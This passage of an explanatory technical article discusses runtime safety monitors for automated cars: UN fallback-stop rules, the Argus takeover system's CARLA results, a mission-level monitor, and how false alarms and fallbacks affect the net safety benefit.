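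UN Regulation No. 157 gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", braking to a standstill at a target of no more than 4 metres per second squared. From the maximum permitted speed of 130 km/h, the wait and the stop together take at least 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. The system normally keeps driving during the ten-second wait, which is too long if an oracle has predicted a crash in three seconds. The regulation does allow an immediate stop after a severe failure, and it requires an emergency manoeuvre when a collision is imminent. It classes any braking above 5 metres per second squared as an emergency manoeuvre, so a car that braked at 6 after every alarm would make an emergency stop for every false alarm.

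For fully automated vehicles, European Union rules require a stop in the safest possible place, with the same deceleration target of 4 metres per second squared. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for such vehicles in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, guidance proposed for those rules lists several possible outcomes: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. Stopping in the lane from 30 mph takes about four seconds, but reaching a parking spot may take minutes and requires a working driving system.

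Remote help is unlikely to prevent a crash three seconds away. An operator who reacted as fast as the average driver in the takeover studies would use up nearly all of that time, not counting any delay in the video link. The EU's performance requirements set no deadline for a remote operator to respond. The operator's main task comes after the car has stopped. Before it moves off again, the operator or the car's own checks must confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

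How the car can usefully respond depends on what the oracle predicts. An estimate like ReSonAte's, that heavy rain has made the next ten minutes dangerous, leaves time to hand over control or drive to a safe place. A prediction of a collision within three seconds leaves time only to brake, steer or switch planners automatically.

### Argus takes over from the planner

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) checks the safety of every trajectory an end-to-end driving system plans, and takes over the driving while those trajectories fail that check.

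To detect a collision hazard, Argus locates nearby road users in the camera images. It then predicts how the car and the other vehicles will move over the next three seconds, using a simple model of how vehicles steer and accelerate. It assumes that pedestrians will keep their speed and direction. Argus draws a box around each road user, and the vehicles' boxes grow over the three seconds because the predictions become less certain. If the car's box overlaps another, Argus records the earliest predicted time of collision. It counts this as a hazard only if that time is no later than the one predicted in the previous frame. When the driving system has started to brake, the predicted collision moves further into the future, so Argus doesn't interfere.

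With the settings Wang and colleagues chose, Argus takes over when four of the last five frames show a hazard. It also intervenes when the car is about to run a stop sign or red light, or has been stopped too long for no reason.

Argus then plots a smooth path to the next navigation point and searches for a detour wherever an obstacle blocks the path. It sets the speed by applying a standard car-following formula to the vehicle ahead, anyone it expects to hit and any stop signal, and using the lowest result. Argus returns control to the driving system after 20 frames (one second) without a hazard.

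The main test used 220 short routes with hazards in the CARLA simulator. A run succeeds if the car finishes the route in time without a violation. The driving score, out of 100, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

| Driving system | Success, alone → with Argus | Driving score | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% → 32.7% | 39.3 → 60.2 | 8.2 → 4.3 |
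| UniAD | 14.1% → 39.6% | 44.6 → 68.6 | 10.7 → 4.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% → 39.1% | 43.3 → 67.0 | 10.7 → 5.2 |
| Apollo | 12.7% → 36.8% | 37.2 → 60.6 | not reported |

This is a large improvement in driving outcomes, but the abstract's figures make it look larger. The reported 150% increase in driving score is the average of a 54% increase on these short routes and a 247% increase on 20 long ones. On the long routes, scores rose from less than 1 to about 2 out of 100, and no system completed any route successfully, with or without Argus. The abstract also reports that Argus prevented 64% of violations, but that figure is an equally weighted average of the reductions in collisions, ignored stop signals and stalling. Collisions on the short routes fell by 51%.

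Four or five collisions per kilometre is still a terrible record. Poor perception explains only part of it, because UniAD still had 3.9 collisions per kilometre when the simulator gave Argus everyone's true position. Wang and colleagues also argue formally that Argus keeps the car safe if its perception and its model of how vehicles move are accurate. The model was evidently often wrong, since it assumes that other drivers hold their steering and acceleration constant for three seconds, and they don't. The argument also covers only the hazards that Argus checks for, and it rules out only running into whatever is ahead.

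Two details would matter in a real car. First, the car-following formula sets comfortable braking at 20 metres per second squared, which is five times the UN's target for a fallback stop and about twice what good tyres can manage on a dry road. Second, UniAD took 0.53 seconds to process each frame, although the simulator produced 20 frames per simulated second, so the simulator must have paused the traffic while UniAD ran. On a road, with the same hardware, Argus would use about two seconds of a three-second warning to collect four hazardous plans and check the last one.

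### Safe driving that fails the task

A car can fail without colliding with anything, for example by missing a required stop, taking a route it can't finish, or entering a closed area, as Waymo's cars did. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Tsai and Hariri describe a monitor they built for such failures.

The monitor receives each high-level command, such as a change of lane or speed, before the car carries it out. It predicts the car's state at each step over a short horizon and checks whether the car would be too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, and whether it could still complete its task. The task is to pass certain checkpoints and reach a goal without entering restricted areas or using up a fixed fuel budget. If any predicted step fails a check, the monitor rejects the command, and a fallback controller keeps the car in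 its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a simple motorway simulator, using a planner they made faulty on purpose. They ran 108 drives with each method.

| Monitor | Tasks completed | Faults detected | Fallbacks per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Checks the task's current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Predicts collisions only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| ORCA, a collision-avoidance method | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
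| Simplex, which switches to a safe controller | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Predicts both collisions and task failure | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The three collision monitors could not have detected any of the task faults, because they had no information about the checkpoints, restricted areas or budget. The faults were also exactly the three kinds that the new monitor checks for. The comparison illustrates the difference between driving safely and completing a task, but it doesn't show how well the new monitor would handle faults its designers hadn't expected.

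The monitor in the second row used the rules of the task and detected 41% of the faults, yet the car completed no more tasks than with no monitor. Tsai and Hariri explain that the monitor often intervened after the task had become very hard to complete.

Tsai and Hariri examined 30 of the successful monitor's failures, and the fallback had been active in every one. The car breached the basic driving-safety limits in 24 of them, and most of the 30 happened in dense traffic. Better detection alone would not have helped much in these drives, because slowing down in the lane wasn't enough.

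### Why prediction scores can't show a safety gain

The car's response to a warning changes what happens next, and therefore what a researcher can measure. Wang and colleagues report that a takeover came in the three seconds before 94% of violations, and that 64% of takeovers were necessary, meaning that a violation followed within three seconds. They don't make clear whether Argus was in control during the drives in which the violations occurred. If it was, a takeover that prevented a crash would count as unnecessary. If it wasn't, the recorded violation happened in a different drive, where the traffic may have developed differently.

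A warning's effect on safety also depends on the fallback. In a smaller test on ten routes, Wang and colleagues kept Argus's hazard-detection rules but replaced its response with plain car-following. VAD's success rate fell from 60% to 20%, and its collisions rose from none to 8.2 per kilometre.

Needless interventions have a cost that recall doesn't show. Another test on the ten routes varied the size of the boxes that Argus draws around road users, with UniAD driving:

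| Boxes | Recall | Precision | Success | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 67% | 67% | 40% | 77.5 |
| Moderately enlarged | 100% | 67% | 60% | 83.6 |
| Greatly enlarged | 100% | 43% | 20% | 63.9 |

With the largest boxes, Argus caught every violation, but it drove worse than it did with true-size boxes, when it missed a third of them. The test covered only ten routes, and because the routes have a time limit, some of the failures may have been delays. Still, a researcher could not have used recall alone to tell the best of the three settings from the worst.

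A needless stop can cause a crash if the driver behind is too close or inattentive. Ferreira and colleagues say that stopping for every object a sensor detects would be far too cautious, and suggest stopping for a pedestrian but only slowing a little for a moving vehicle. Such harm may not appear in official reports. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE noted that the draft UN rules didn't require companies to report a fallback that ended in an unsafe place or led to conflicts on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

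A rough calculation shows how small the risk from each needless response has to be. If a car would fail once in 830 hours, its oracle catches 77% of failures, and its response prevents half of those, the system prevents 0.385 failures on average over 830 hours. At one false alarm an hour, the car also responds needlessly 830 times in that period. If more than about one in 2,200 of those needless responses causes an equally serious crash, the car would be safer without the oracle. Gentle slowing might well meet this limit, but stopping in a motorway lane probably would not.

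The fallback may also fail in the conditions that set off the alarm. Argus uses cameras to find obstacles, as do the planners it monitors, so darkness or spray could mislead both. Wang and colleagues exclude sensor faults and control delays from Argus's scope. Poor tyre grip would limit the fallback even if it detected every obstacle. On snow that allows braking at only 2 metres per second squared, the car in the first example would need 3.9 seconds' warning to stop before an obstacle, instead of 1.6 or 2.2.

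### Measuring the net effect

To find out whether an oracle makes a car safer, researchers have to let it intervene and record all the consequences. These include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car, unsafe stopping places, unfinished trips and lost time. Researchers can start by running the same driving system on the same routes with and without the oracle, as Wang and colleagues did. Most of the driving should be uneventful, because a test made up of hazards gives the oracle few chances to intervene needlessly. The simulated drivers behind the car should sometimes be distracted, since needless stops will look harmless if those drivers always brake in time.

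Two further comparisons would show where any benefit comes from. The first would have the fallback take over as often and for as long as it does with the oracle, but at random moments. If this prevented as many crashes, the benefit would come from more cautious driving, and the oracle's predictions would add nothing. The second would have the fallback drive all the time. Wang and colleagues report neither, so Argus's simple planner might have done better than UniAD on these routes by driving the whole way.

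A simulator also allows a closer look at each alarm. Researchers can save the state of the traffic when the alarm goes off, then continue once with the response and once without it. An invented set of 1,000 alarms might give these results:

| | No crash with the response | Crash with the response |
|---|---|---|
| No crash without the response | 930 | 10 |
| Crash without the response | 50 | 10 |

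Only 60 of the 1,000 alarms came before a crash that would otherwise have happened, so precision is 6%. Yet the response reduced crashes from 60 to 20, preventing 50 and causing 10 new ones. A test of predictions alone would have recorded the alarms that led to those 10 as ordinary false alarms. Each branch should run several times with different traffic behaviour, and long enough to include what happens after the car stops.

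The same comparison on real roads would take about 72,000 hours of driving for each group of cars. This assumes that the oracle prevents 38.5% of failures, as in the calculation above, and causes none, and that cars without it fail once every 830 hours. A standard statistical test would then need about 87 failures in the cars without the oracle to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
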